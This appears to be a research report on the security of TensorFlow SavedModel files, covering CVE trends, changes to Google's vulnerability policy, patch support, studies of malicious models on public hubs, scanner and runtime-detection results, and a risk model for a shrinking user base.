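|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-33976 | July 2024 | TensorFlow | An operation crashes on input of the wrong shape |
| CVE-2025-0649 | May 2025 | TensorFlow Serving | A crafted request crashes the server |
| CVE-2025-55556 | September 2025 | TensorFlow | A compiled layer gives random results |
| CVE-2025-55559 | September 2025 | TensorFlow | Denial of service |
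| CVE-2026-2492 | February 2026 | TensorFlow | A local user can gain another user's permissions |

The corrected figures are 21 for 2023, one for 2024, three for 2025 and at least one for 2026. With numbers this small, a single doubtful record can create an apparent trend. CVE-2025-55556 is arguably an ordinary bug, because it makes a model give wrong answers and its description mentions no attacker, but stack.watch files it under "Embedded Malicious Code".

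The 2026 flaw is that TensorFlow's HDF5 library loads plugins from an unsecured location. An attacker who already has a limited account on the machine can use this to run code as another user. A malicious SavedModel might help, since a file operation could in principle write the plugin, but the record contains no such case.

The year in an advisory's number can also mislead, because the flaw may have been fixed years earlier. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3102* (2026), an advisory for Python users published on 9 July 2026, describes how an attacker can crash TensorFlow by altering a SavedModel on disk so that part of an operation's definition appears twice. TensorFlow's developers fixed this in version 2.8.0, released in February 2022. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3312* and *PYSEC-2026-3383* also describe flaws fixed in 2022. Counting advisories by the year in their number would therefore suggest that TensorFlow's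 security had suddenly become worse.

The reissued advisories are still useful because a security scanner that reads this database can now warn people running the affected versions. For the SavedModel flaw, these include 1.15.5, the last release of TensorFlow 1.

### Have the old flaws run out?

Repairs must account for some of the fall in reported flaws. Researchers found many of these flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many strange inputs until something crashes. A developer then fixes the flaw by adding a check to the operation. With about 400 such flaws already on record, easy ones should be harder to find.

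But researchers were still finding flaws closely related to old ones at the end of 2022. GitLab lists a crash in SobolSample, an operation that generates evenly spread numbers, as "another instance" of one already known. A flaw in an operation that stores values in a list was also a new instance of a known one. Debian's *CVE-2022-23594* repeats the developers' warning that fuzzing had found several weaknesses in the code that converts a SavedModel's graph into another internal form, and that others might exist.

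Reports of crashes also continued after the CVEs stopped. TensorFlow's page on the bug-reporting platform huntr, *tensorflow / tensorflow*, has entries from 2024 for faults in operations that split arrays, multiply matrices and shrink three-dimensional data. These resemble the flaws common in the lists for 2021 and 2022, but huntr marks them "informative" and gives them no CVE number. Some may be mistaken, as huntr marks other reports as invalid or spam. Even so, TensorFlow's developers seem unlikely to have repaired nearly everything by March 2023.

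### Are fewer people looking?

A few people were responsible for much of the peak. In its 2021 list, TensorFlow credits at least six advisories in a row to Ying Wang and Yakun Zhang, two researchers at the Chinese company Baidu. Of the five highest-numbered advisories on the 2023 list, it credits four to a team at Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, and one to Google's reward programme for open-source software. When so few people report so many of the flaws, the count can fall by dozens because one team moves to another project.

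It is hard to tell whether a team stopped reporting flaws because it lost interest in TensorFlow or because Google changed its rules and no longer accepted the kind of flaw the team was good at finding.

Researchers have little financial reason to keep reporting TensorFlow flaws. In July 2025, huntr offered $0 for a TensorFlow flaw of any severity. The only payment listed on its TensorFlow page is $75, for an insecure temporary file that received a CVE number in 2022. Google may still pay for some flaws, and its security policy directs reports to its Bug Hunters site. But that policy excludes SavedModels that only use file operations as intended.

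There is no clear sign of a current bounty specifically for SavedModel flaws. Huntr's TensorFlow page covers the framework's code, but another programme could reward flaws in the format. Some people are still looking for flaws, since Huntr registered the 2026 Keras flaw that let an external SavedModel bypass safe mode.

### A narrower definition of a vulnerability

Google used to treat behaviour outside an operation's specification as a vulnerability. Under the policy TensorFlow had in November 2019, an operation that was supposed to add numbers but wrote beyond its own memory was vulnerable, even if only a malicious model would make it do so. A graph that used a file-writing operation to write a file was behaving normally.

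Under the present policy, TensorFlow recognises memory corruption as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". In other words, the model must be harmless and realistic, and the attacker must do the damage from outside, for example with a crafted image. Three older flaws show the difference:

- CVE-2023-25660 crashed TensorFlow when a printing operation had one of its settings at zero. The model's author chooses that setting, so the flaw would probably not count today.
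- CVE-2022-23594 let an attacker alter a SavedModel on disk and, in some circumstances, read or write outside the proper bounds of memory. It is a more serious flaw, but again the attacker has to supply the model, so it would not count either.
- CVE-2023-25661 let a user crash a normal model that contained a common three-dimensional layer by sending it data with a dimension of zero. This one might still count because the model is harmless, although the flaw causes a crash rather than memory corruption.

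Even when a model is harmless, Google's policy limits which flaws count as vulnerabilities. Google considers only certain kinds of input safe to accept from strangers, including PNG images, WAV sound files and CSV tables. A flaw in TensorFlow's handling of video would not count, because the policy already tells users to process untrusted video in a sandbox. A model that brings down a server it shares with other models would not count either.

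The policy asks anyone who reports memory corruption in a model to demonstrate the attack on one of the models that Alphabet, Google's parent company, published on tfhub.dev. That site now redirects to Kaggle, a small inconvenience. A bigger difficulty is that companies use TensorFlow for many things that Alphabet's public models do not do. A researcher who found a flaw in an operation common in fraud detectors but absent from those models could not demonstrate it in the way Google asks.

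#### When the rule changed

Google probably adopted the new rule between March 2023 and May 2024, though surviving copies of TensorFlow's policy file, SECURITY.md, do not give an exact date. The flaws published in March 2023 include several that only a model's author could trigger, such as the one in the printing operation, which suggests that Google was still applying the old rule then. A copy of the policy stored on 20 May 2024 contains the new rule.

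The records stopped at the start of this period. If Google changed the rule in the spring or summer of 2023, the change could explain most of what followed. If it waited until early 2024, something else kept the count near zero for almost a year, perhaps an unwritten change of practice. On huntr, two reports of crashing operations hint at such a change. They are dated 31 March 2023, days after the last large group of CVEs appeared, and are labelled "not applicable".

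The new rule cannot explain why the count fell between 2021 and 2022, or why the March 2023 group was fairly small. Repairs and a loss of interest explain those better, but neither is likely to have cut new records from 21 in three days to almost none.

The rule is also limited because Google doesn't control every CVE number. MITRE's *TensorFlow HDF5 Library Uncontrolled Search Path Element Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) names the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports flaws, as the body that assigned the 2026 number. Researchers could try to get other TensorFlow flaws numbered the same way, but few seem to have.

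#### Is the rule reasonable?

There is a good case for the change. Someone who supplies a malicious model can already use TensorFlow's file and network operations, so being able to cause a crash often gives the attacker nothing new. The old rule also created a lot of work. For many of the flaws fixed in November 2022, the developers had to add the fix to four versions of TensorFlow, and users had to decide whether each alert mattered to them.

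Very few of these alerts seem to have mattered in practice. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* counts 432 TensorFlow CVEs since 2019, of which 260 have public exploit code. None of the 432 is in the US agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. (The total equals the sum of stack.watch's yearly figures, so the two trackers probably share a source and its mistakes.) Attacks on prediction servers may go unnoticed, but the lack of known exploitation across so many flaws still gives some support to Google's view that most of them were unimportant.

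The harm falls mainly on careful users, because memory corruption sometimes gives an attacker more power than a graph's file operations do. CVE-2022-41900, a flaw in an operation that shrinks images, could lead to remote code execution, according to stack.watch. If a company follows Google's advice and runs a downloaded model in a sandbox with no network access, an attacker can do little with file operations alone. But a memory error may let the attacker run their own code and look for a way out of the sandbox.

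A company that inspects graphs has a similar problem. It might approve a SavedModel because the graph contains only arithmetic operations, even though the file is designed to exploit a flaw in one of them. If Google does not treat the flaw as a vulnerability, the company may find no CVE record of it. The developers may still fix it as an ordinary bug, but users of older versions get no notice that the fix concerns their security.

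The rule is a sensible way to ration maintainers' time, but the new definition leaves out nearly all the flaws that crafted SavedModels exploit, so readers can learn almost nothing about such files from CVE counts since 2023. The counts also omit problems elsewhere in TensorFlow's supply chain. For example, Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack* describes a weakness in TensorFlow's release process that Google accepted as critical.

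### The flaw that waited 14 months for a record

Slow disclosure can make a recent year look safer than it was. TensorFlow's developers fixed CVE-2023-33976, a crash in the upper_bound operation, on 30 May 2023. The fix reached users on 5 July in versions 2.12.1 and 2.13.0. The CVE record did not appear until 30 July 2024.

The flaw's CVE record might have taken longer to appear without outside help. Birney (2025) explains in *Safety CLI Team Uncovers Unpublished Vulnerability in TensorFlow* that analysts at a security company noticed the fix in TensorFlow's release notes. They found that somebody had reserved a CVE number for the flaw but never published the record, and they asked the maintainers to publish it. Until the record appeared, a company that relied on CVE records to decide when to update had no reason to replace an affected version.

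The record lists the fix as forthcoming in TensorFlow 2.13, so someone probably wrote it before July 2023 and then set it aside. That would fit a change of policy in mid-2023, because the new rule excludes this kind of flaw, but the maintainers may simply have forgotten the record.

Slow disclosure is a weak explanation for the overall fall in reported flaws. In this case, it moved one flaw from 2023 to 2024. To explain the difference between 2022 and 2023, more than a hundred finished records would have to be still unpublished, and there is no sign of that.

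### A flaw in TensorFlow Serving

CVE-2025-0649 is more relevant than most of the others to organisations with old SavedModels, because an attacker can exploit it without touching the model. TensorFlow Serving accepts requests in JSON, a text format in which lists can contain other lists. The server turned this data back into text using a function that called itself for each level of nesting, with no limit on the number of levels. A request with enough nested lists would use up the memory available for these calls and crash the server.

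INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0649* (2025) gives two severity scores, 8.9 and 7.5, under different versions of the same rating system. According to GCVE (2025), Google assigned the CVE number itself, and CISA knew of no attacks but judged that attackers could automate them. The flaw fits Google's current definition of a vulnerability well, since it affects a server whose models are all harmless. Google evidently still publishes flaws that meet that definition.

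The records conflict on which version fixes the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-0649* (2025) lists 2.18.0 as the last affected version. Snyk's *Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling Affecting tensorflow/serving package* (2025) recommends upgrading to 2.18.0-rc0, a trial release that came before 2.18.0. A company that followed Snyk's advice might still have the flaw, so a version after 2.18.0 is safer.

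### When fixes for old versions stopped

A backport is a security fix applied to an older version that people still use. TensorFlow's developers used to make backports to several versions at once, and the release dates in CERN's copy of the Python package index show when this ended. These are some of the dates on which patches came out:

| Date | Versions that received a patch |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2020 | 1.15, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 |
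| 15 June 2021 | 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 |
| 2 February 2022 | 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 |
| 16 November 2022 | 2.8, 2.9, 2.10 |
| 20 March 2023 | 2.11 |
| 13 August 2025 | 2.19 |

TensorFlow last patched several older versions together in November 2022. In the notes for version 2.11.1, released in March 2023, it announced that it would not patch that version again. Users could upgrade or apply later security fixes themselves.

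Since then, no version has received more than one patch. Most of these patches came out on the same day as the next version or a day or two before it, so they were final cleanups rather than continuing support. Some had little to do with security. TensorFlow's March 2025 notes for 2.18.1, for example, have an empty "Security" heading, followed by dependency changes and a warning about TensorFlow Lite. Version 2.20 had received no patch when 2.21 replaced it.

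The support period has therefore become much shorter. Version 2.1 came out in January 2020 and received its last patch 17 months later. Version 2.19 received its last patch five months after its release.

A company that chose version 2.10 for its SavedModels in 2022 can install 2.10.1, but that release has none of the fixes for the 21 TensorFlow flaws published in March 2023. To get them, the company has to upgrade to 2.11.1 or later, which may break custom operations or other software that depends on the old version.

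It can also make its own backport. TensorFlow (2026) lists the steps: copy the source code, switch to the branch for the old version, apply the change, resolve any conflicts, run the tests, and build the package. An experienced team could do this for one known flaw. Finding out which changes to copy may be harder, now that many memory errors no longer receive a CVE record.

Some very old versions of TensorFlow are still downloaded often. pepy.tech's *tensorflow*, which counts package downloads, ranked 1.15.5 second among versions in the quarter to mid-June 2026, with 9.4 million downloads, against 16.8 million for 2.21.0. Google released 1.15.5 in January 2021 and has not patched it since. Download counts do not measure how many organisations use a version, but these show that some programs are still installing one that lacks more than five years of fixes.

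### Google's promise since March 2026

In March 2026, Google promised quicker security fixes, with patches "as required". It had released no patch by late August, when TensorFlow's package page still listed 2.21.0 as the latest version.

Google may still have kept its promise. No new TensorFlow flaw appears to have received a CVE number in those months, so Google may have considered nothing urgent. But users depend on Google to decide both what counts as a vulnerability and when a patch is required. Google could wait until the next ordinary release to fix a memory error that only a crafted SavedModel can trigger, without breaking its promise.

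TensorFlow's security policy says that the developers will generally fix vulnerabilities in batches, with each "quarterly release", but the last three main versions each came out four to seven months after the one before.

Google also updated TensorFlow Serving and TFX in June 2026, though not mainly for security. The new Serving version is outside the range affected by the JSON flaw.

The HDF5 flaw would have been a useful test of the promise, but its record appeared two weeks earlier. NVD links to a fix in TensorFlow's source code but doesn't name the first version that contains it. Users of older versions may get the fix from somebody other than Google. Wiz reports that Debian, which distributes a free operating system, has repaired the flaw in its package of TensorFlow 2.14.1, a version Google last patched in November 2023.

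## How often are malicious SavedModels found, and would they be noticed?

No large study of a model hub has confirmed a SavedModel with a malicious graph. This is weak evidence that such files are rare, because the studies examined few or no SavedModels. Scanners on Hugging Face check the format, but a warning often means only that a model contains an operation an attacker could use.

### Malicious models on public hubs

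#### The 2024 study

*Models Are Codes* describes a study conducted with Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. A detection system called MalHug ran on this copy for more than three months and analysed 705,991 models. MalHug extracted any suspicious code from pickle and Keras files without running them, then traced what the code did with its data. For example, it could detect code that collected system information and passed it to a network function. Researchers also reviewed the results by hand.

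They found 91 malicious models. By format, the results were:

| Format | Files | Suspicious items | Malicious models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and other pickle-based formats | 362,589 | 3,853 | 76 |
| Keras | 17,739 | 72 | 15 |
| TensorFlow | 16,395 | 35 | None reported |

The last two rows overlap because the study counted .pb files, the type that holds a SavedModel's graph, under both Keras and TensorFlow. The TensorFlow row also includes TensorFlow Lite models and checkpoints, so the number of SavedModels is unknown.

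About one pickle-based file in 4,800 was malicious. At the same rate, three or four of the TensorFlow files would have been malicious, but the study was not designed to confirm such cases. MalHug marked 35 uses of TensorFlow operations, such as reading or writing files, as potentially unsafe. It did not analyze them further because the researchers reasoned that these operations cannot directly run system commands. This reasoning is weak, because a model can gain control of a machine indirectly by overwriting the right file. All 35 may still be harmless, since many legitimate models read files.

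The 15 malicious Keras models used Lambda layers. MalHug checked for these layers in both Keras's HDF5 files and SavedModels, and the study gives no breakdown of the 15 by format. A few could therefore have been SavedModels, but the harmful part would have been Python code that Keras loads, not an operation in the graph.

#### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Later counts are larger but even less informative about SavedModels. According to Digregorio and colleagues, by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These are warnings rather than confirmed attacks, and the totals are not split by format.

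In June 2026, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reported a scan of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, of which 23 were malicious. The researchers collected only PyTorch and Keras file types, so the scan included no SavedModels.

Ali and Case's November study, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), did include TensorFlow. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, of which 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on the Chinese hub ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face and all in pickle or related formats.

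Most of the 41 were probably tests. At least 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware. They continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, of which they again describe two as real-world cases. They do not give the formats of these 105 models.

Some public SavedModels have security warnings. Protect AI's *Retr0REG / tensormeow*, a scan result from June 2025, rates one "Unsafe" because it contains an unsafe operation that would run during prediction. The result doesn't show what the operation does, so the model could be an attack, a researcher's test or something harmless.

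### Demonstrations by researchers

Researchers have shown repeatedly that malicious SavedModels work. The best-known examples come from *My model is malware to you*, published in May 2025, which called the security of sharing TensorFlow models "under-investigated". Its researchers released four working attacks built from legitimate TensorFlow operations:

- One sends a private file to the attacker.
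- One reveals the victim's internet address.
- One plants a Python file that other programs may later run.
- One adds the attacker's key to the victim's machine, so that the attacker can log in.

In September 2025, Nabeel and Starov of Palo Alto Networks presented an AI system that searches TensorFlow's source code for functions an attacker could misuse. These functions remain in a saved model and can read or write files, or send or receive data. People check the results because the AI sometimes writes example code that does not work. The researchers built two demonstration attacks, one that steals data and one that installs malware.

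Both demonstrations depend partly on calling Python code from the graph. HiddenLayer found in 2023 that SavedModels do not preserve such calls, so it is unclear whether these two attacks would work on another person's machine. The broader finding doesn't depend on these two attacks, because the four from May 2025 worked when other researchers tested them.

Runtime research also uncovered the Keras flaw that let an outside SavedModel bypass safe mode. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* reports finding the flaw during a study of how harmless models behaved, and describes four more attacks built with it. Keras's developers told the researchers they already knew about the flaw.

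### Confirmed damage

None of these studies identifies a person or company harmed by a malicious SavedModel, but they were not designed to find victims, and they identify none for pickle files either. One of the real-world cases that Ali and Case found was a PyTorch model that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. It had 108 downloads in three days, but nobody has reported how many led to a break-in, and some may have come from automated scanners.

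A victim might also never connect the damage to a model. If a SavedModel copied a cloud password and the attacker used it a month later, investigators might record the incident as a stolen password.

### Why so few discoveries?

The number of malicious SavedModels that a study should expect to find depends on three things:

expected discoveries = SavedModels examined × share that are malicious × chance of catching each one

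A low result can therefore mean that attacks are rare, that the study examined few SavedModels or that its checks were poor.

The small number of SavedModels in the November 2026 study is enough to explain the result. TensorFlow and Keras together made up 0.8% of the models, or about 1,160. Across all formats, about one model in 3,500 was malicious. If SavedModels were malicious at the same rate and the scanner caught every malicious file, the expected number of discoveries among 1,160 SavedModels would be 0.33, and the most likely number would be zero. The researchers would have needed about 10,600 SavedModels to have a 95% chance of finding at least one malicious file.

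Attacks may well be rare too. Pickle is easier to exploit and PyTorch has many more users, so an attacker with no particular victim in mind will usually do better with a pickle file. A SavedModel makes most sense for an attacker who knows the target company uses TensorFlow.

Such an attacker would have little reason to use a public hub. A study of public hubs would miss an attacker who replaces a model in a company's own storage or emails a malicious one to an engineer.

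Old models are another gap in the evidence. Ali and Case scanned six weeks of new uploads, and the June study took files only from repositories last updated in 2025. Neither would have found a malicious SavedModel that someone uploaded in 2021 and never changed. The 10,000 models from Kaggle were also new, so their clean result does not cover the older models that Kaggle took over from TensorFlow Hub.

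### What the scanners on Hugging Face check

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload and shows users the most severe result. They cover the two formats as follows:

| Scanner | Pickle | SavedModel |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV and VirusTotal | General malware | General malware |
| Hugging Face's pickle scan | Python modules that the file imports | Not covered |
| Protect AI | Unsafe functions | File operations and unknown operations |
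| JFrog | Malicious code | File reads and writes, and the paths they use |

A pickle file therefore gets a dedicated check as well as the commercial checks from Protect AI and JFrog, while a SavedModel depends mainly on the commercial ones. SavedModels get even less scrutiny on Kaggle, which has no documented malware scan.

No one has published a measurement of how well Hugging Face's scanners detect malicious SavedModels. Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners on Keras models and on Skops, a format for simpler statistical models. None of the scanners supported Skops, so they missed two malicious Skops files, and Hugging Face labelled both "Safe". Protect AI had reported "No issue" for files it could not properly check. SavedModel is a supported format, but a clean label still covers only the threats for which a scanner has rules.

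Hugging Face's checks miss many malicious pickle files too. When Ali and Case found 41 malicious models, Hugging Face had fully flagged six and partly flagged one. This result probably understates how well Hugging Face detects ordinary malware, because many of the 41 were built to get past scanners. It had flagged one of the two real-world cases.

Users may trust these labels too much. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with scanners.

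#### What a warning means

Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI use the same rules for SavedModels. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* and its related entries describe three:

- **Unknown operations.** The model contains a custom operation, which could be malicious but may have an ordinary purpose.
- **Potentially malicious operations.** The model contains a standard operation that an attacker could misuse, such as one that writes files.
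- **File-reading operations.** The model contains an operation that can read arbitrary files. Palo Alto Networks treats this as suspicious because, together with other techniques, it could leak data.

A warning under any of these rules shows that an attack is possible, not that one exists. For example, Protect AI's *keras-io / TF_Decision_Trees* rates a model "Suspicious" because it contains unknown operations. Judging by its name, the model probably uses Google's decision-tree add-on, which needs its own operations. Palo Alto Networks' *svnfs / trt_resnet50_keras* gives the same rating to what looks like a standard image model converted for NVIDIA hardware. Protect AI's *alexanderkroner / MSI-Net* rates a model "Unsafe" under the rule on potentially malicious operations, without evidence that the model harms anyone.

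JFrog's approach should be more precise, because it also checks which file an operation would read or write. However, JFrog describes checks on only two operations, one that reads files and one that writes them, and gives no error rate. Digregorio and colleagues found that JFrog rated harmless Lambda layers in Keras files as malicious.

Open-source scanners have the same difficulty. Ali and Case ran four of them on the SavedModel attacks from May 2025. Two, PickleScan and Fickling, do not support the format. Protect AI's ModelScan flagged two of the four attacks, and ModelAudit flagged all four. But both tools gave the same warnings for harmless models that contained the same operations, so Ali and Case did not count any of the flags as detections.

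This is a strict standard, since a cautious user would still have received a warning. But people stop paying attention to warnings if nearly all of them are false. When the four scanners checked 10,000 models of all formats, they flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious. A user who investigated every warning would have inspected about 70 models for each real case.

Nabeel and Starov propose using a large language model to search a model's graph for suspicious sequences of operations. A file read followed by a network transfer, for example, is more worrying than a file read alone. They do not report how many malicious models this would catch or how many harmless ones it would flag.

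### Watching a model while it runs

The June and November studies both run the model in a controlled environment and record its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to another computer. A malicious graph must make these requests to affect the machine, whatever operations it uses.

#### How the two systems work

The June system, RE-MOAT, works from a list of normal behaviour:

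1. The researchers ran 600 harmless models that they had generated, including 100 SavedModels, and about 1,000 models from Hugging Face.
2. They checked the recorded actions by hand and listed the legitimate ones for each framework and stage of use.
3. To test a new model, RE-MOAT first completes TensorFlow's ordinary setup, then records what happens while the model loads or makes a prediction.
4. It reports any action that is not on the list.

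This works because models built with the same framework make very similar requests. An image classifier, for example, rarely needs to contact a server, whereas a text editor may legitimately open almost any file.

ModelShield, the November system, looks for known kinds of attack. It generates an input of the right type, such as a random image, and runs the model on it. It then links each system call to the step that caused it and compares the sequence with 195 patterns. One pattern is opening a file of login keys, reading it, connecting to an outside address and sending data.

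#### Results

| | RE-MOAT (June) | ModelShield (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Public models or files scanned | 77,974 | 145,000 |
| Malicious ones found | 23 | 41 |
| Malicious SavedModels in the tests | 4 | 4 |
| Of these, caught | 4 | 4 |
| Malicious pickle files caught | 59 of 80 | 47 of 84 |
| False alarms on harmless pickle files | 0 of 254 | 0 of 252 |

RE-MOAT also caught the four attacks in which a Keras model loads a malicious SavedModel.

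The pickle results come from almost the same set of files, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as malicious. Many of the missed files only print a message. The RE-MOAT paper argues that such files do no harm and relabels 21 of them as benign. With these labels, its system catches all 59 malicious files and still has no false alarms. Ali and Case keep the original labels and explain the misses. Sixteen files only print text, four are meant for Windows, and five needed software that was not installed. ModelShield caught those five once the software was available.

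A fairer test of ModelShield may be the eight malicious models its makers confirmed among the 10,000 described above. It caught five. Two of the others crashed before their harmful code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further. ModelShield and the other scanners may all have missed other malicious models.

#### How much this says about SavedModels

Both studies used the same four SavedModel attacks, so they provide less evidence than two studies of different attacks would. A system that catches half of all malicious SavedModels would have a one-in-sixteen chance of catching all four. The false-alarm rate for SavedModels is also unknown. The 100 harmless SavedModels in the June study helped to define normal behaviour, so they cannot serve as an independent test, and neither study reports results for a separate set of harmless SavedModels.

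RE-MOAT has a list of normal behaviour for prediction but not for loading a SavedModel, so it could miss a malicious initialisation function that runs while the model loads. ModelShield monitors both loading and prediction.

Neither system can detect an action that does not happen during the test. HiddenLayer's image model, which leaked a file only in response to particular images, would probably behave normally when given a random one. ModelShield might miss the leak even with the right image, because the model leaks the file through its answers and makes no network connection of its own. ModelShield generally does not flag a model for reading a sensitive file unless another harmful step follows.

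A model that needs custom operations will not run unless the tester has installed them. The June study excluded 10,815 files from its scan because they needed extra software, and old SavedModels with custom operations could be difficult to test for the same reason. These SavedModels are also the most likely to trigger a warning about unknown operations.

Speed is less of an obstacle. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 seconds for ModelScan, and one copy of ModelShield can check almost 4,900 models a day. A company with 40 SavedModels could test them all in minutes if it could get them to run.

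### Has research interest fallen?

Interest in attacks on SavedModels has not fallen, even though the format is used less. Some of the most detailed work appeared in 2025, years after most researchers had moved to PyTorch, and both 2026 runtime studies included SavedModels in their tests. By contrast, published reports of memory errors in TensorFlow have almost stopped.

Little of the research on malicious models concerns SavedModels. Researchers can test pickle scanners on a public set of more than 330 labelled files. For SavedModels, the two runtime studies used the same four attacks. Several other recent tools work only on pickle files.

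The format's decline is also starting to affect which models researchers check. The June study's hub scan covered PyTorch and Keras, partly because many people use them and share models in them. Ali and Case left out JAX and several other frameworks partly because they were uncommon, together making up 0.2% of the models. TensorFlow and Keras combined made up 0.8%, not much more.

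## Can total risk fall while the risk to each remaining user rises?

Total risk can fall if the number of users shrinks faster than the risk to each remaining user grows. This is more likely for new downloads than for installed models, because people can stop downloading SavedModels at any time but often keep the ones they have for years.

### A simple model

Two formulas give the number of incidents to expect in a year:

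incidents from new downloads = downloads × share that are malicious × share of malicious models that checks miss

incidents from installed models = servers × yearly chance of compromise for each server

For servers, only attacks through a SavedModel or the software that runs it count. A malicious download counts once, in the year it arrives.

All the numbers in this example are invented. They describe a group of organisations before and after several years of decline:

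| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads a year | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share that are malicious | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share missed by checks | 20% | 60% |
| Incidents from new downloads | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Servers | 500 | 400 |
| Yearly chance of compromise | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Incidents from installed models | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total incidents a year | 0.52 | 0.812 |

Each download becomes three times as dangerous, but incidents from downloads still fall by 40% because there are far fewer of them. Incidents from installed models rise by 60%, because the chance of compromise doubles while the number of servers falls by only a fifth. Total incidents also rise, but only because servers are a much bigger source of incidents than downloads in this example.

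### The break-even points

Incidents from downloads fall as long as:

risk per download after ÷ risk per download before < downloads before ÷ downloads after

In the example, downloads fall to a fifth, so incidents increase only if the risk per download rises more than fivefold. Checks initially miss 20% of malicious files, so if everyone stopped checking, the risk per download would rise exactly fivefold and incidents would return to 0.02 a year. Incidents could exceed that only if the share of downloads that are malicious also rose. If checks missed 60% of malicious files, that share would have to exceed one in 6,000.

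The same rule for servers leaves much less room:

yearly chance after ÷ yearly chance before < servers before ÷ servers after

If the number of servers falls from 500 to 400, total incidents from installed models will be expected to fall only if each server's yearly chance of an incident, initially 0.1%, stays below 0.125%. At 0.12%, expected incidents would fall from 0.5 to 0.48 a year, although each remaining server would be at greater risk than before. If the chance doubled to 0.2%, the number of servers would have to drop below 250 for expected incidents to fall.

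The average risk can also rise without any server becoming less safe. Suppose half of the 500 servers are well maintained, with a 0.05% yearly chance of an incident, and the rest are poorly maintained, with a 0.15% chance. If 100 of the well-maintained servers switch to PyTorch, the average for the remaining 400 rises from 0.1% to about 0.11%, while expected incidents per year fall from 0.5 to 0.45.

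Careful owners may well be the first to leave TensorFlow. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues studied packages on npm, a large collection of JavaScript code. They found that projects that kept their other packages up to date were more likely to remove abandoned ones.

### Do fewer users attract fewer attackers?

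The case for thinking so has four steps:

1. Attackers have to spend time or money before they can attack a format's users.
2. Their reward grows with the number of possible victims.
3. SavedModel has fewer and fewer users.
4. Attackers will therefore put their effort into other formats, and both the malicious share and the yearly chance of compromise will fall.

O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when criminals would turn to Apple's Mac computers. The model assumes that antivirus software stops 80% of attacks on other computers and that Mac users have none. If *f* is the share of computers that are not Macs and *v* is the value of a successful attack, then, as MacSurfer explains, the two targets are equally attractive when:

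(1 − 0.8) × *f* × *v* = (1 − *f*) × *v*

This makes *f* about 83%, so Macs become worth attacking once their share reaches about 17%. Computerwoche gives a figure of around 16%. More generally, if defences on the majority platform stop a share *d* of attacks, the threshold for the minority platform is (1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d*). If they stop 95% of attacks, the threshold is about 5%.

TensorFlow is far below such thresholds on public hubs. Together, TensorFlow and Keras made up 0.8% of the recent uploads that Ali and Case scanned. If that were also their share of potential victims, defences against malicious pickle files would have to stop more than 99% of attacks before SavedModel became the better target. Current defences stop far fewer, so an attacker who uploads a model and waits for anyone to download it should therefore choose pickle.

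Some attackers will still choose the smaller target. According to MacSurfer, the security company Kaspersky saw Mac malware climb steadily from almost nothing in 2003 to around 250 instances four years after O'Donnell's paper. In O'Donnell's simple model, attackers switch at a single point rather than gradually.

#### The cost of an attack

The argument depends heavily on the cost of preparing an attack. Allodi, Massacci and Williams tested this in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, using records of attacks on more than a million computers. They found that attackers who target many people have significant fixed costs and keep using old exploits for years. For more than two years after an attack, a repeat attack on the same software on the same computer was more likely to use the old flaw than a new one.

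Few mass attackers are likely to develop new exploits for a shrinking group of TensorFlow users. But reusing an existing attack takes little effort, and working SavedModel attacks are already public.

An attack that takes little money or effort can be worthwhile even when few users remain. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes criminals who registered the expired web domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. Online shops were still loading code from the old address, and the criminals used it to plant card-stealing software on more than 40 of them. An attacker who took over an abandoned model publisher's account could reach the remaining users in a similar way.

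AI is also making it cheaper to find undiscovered flaws in old code. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found many flaws ten or twenty years old, and one in the operating system OpenBSD that was 27 years old. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost about $20,000, according to VentureBeat. An attacker who could not justify months of expert work on an old version of TensorFlow might pay that.

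#### Targets and hidden users

A decline in TensorFlow's user numbers does little to deter attackers who want to break into one particular bank, because they care whether that bank runs TensorFlow, not how many other companies do.

User numbers can also understate how many people an attacker can reach. Microsoft's Edge browser has a mode that opens pages the way its predecessor, Internet Explorer, did. According to The Hacker News (2025), Microsoft received credible reports in August 2025 that attackers were persuading people to switch to this mode and then exploiting unpatched flaws in the old browser's code. Most of these people probably did not think of themselves as Internet Explorer users. Similarly, some Keras users could have run a stranger's SavedModel without knowing it before the January 2026 fix.

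### Are neglected systems easier to attack?

This argument also has four steps:

1. Old software contains flaws that attackers can find.
2. As the software declines, its developers fix fewer of these flaws in old versions, and owners install fewer of the fixes.
3. Attackers go on exploiting the flaws.
4. Each remaining server therefore becomes more likely to suffer a break-in.

#### Does old code become safer?

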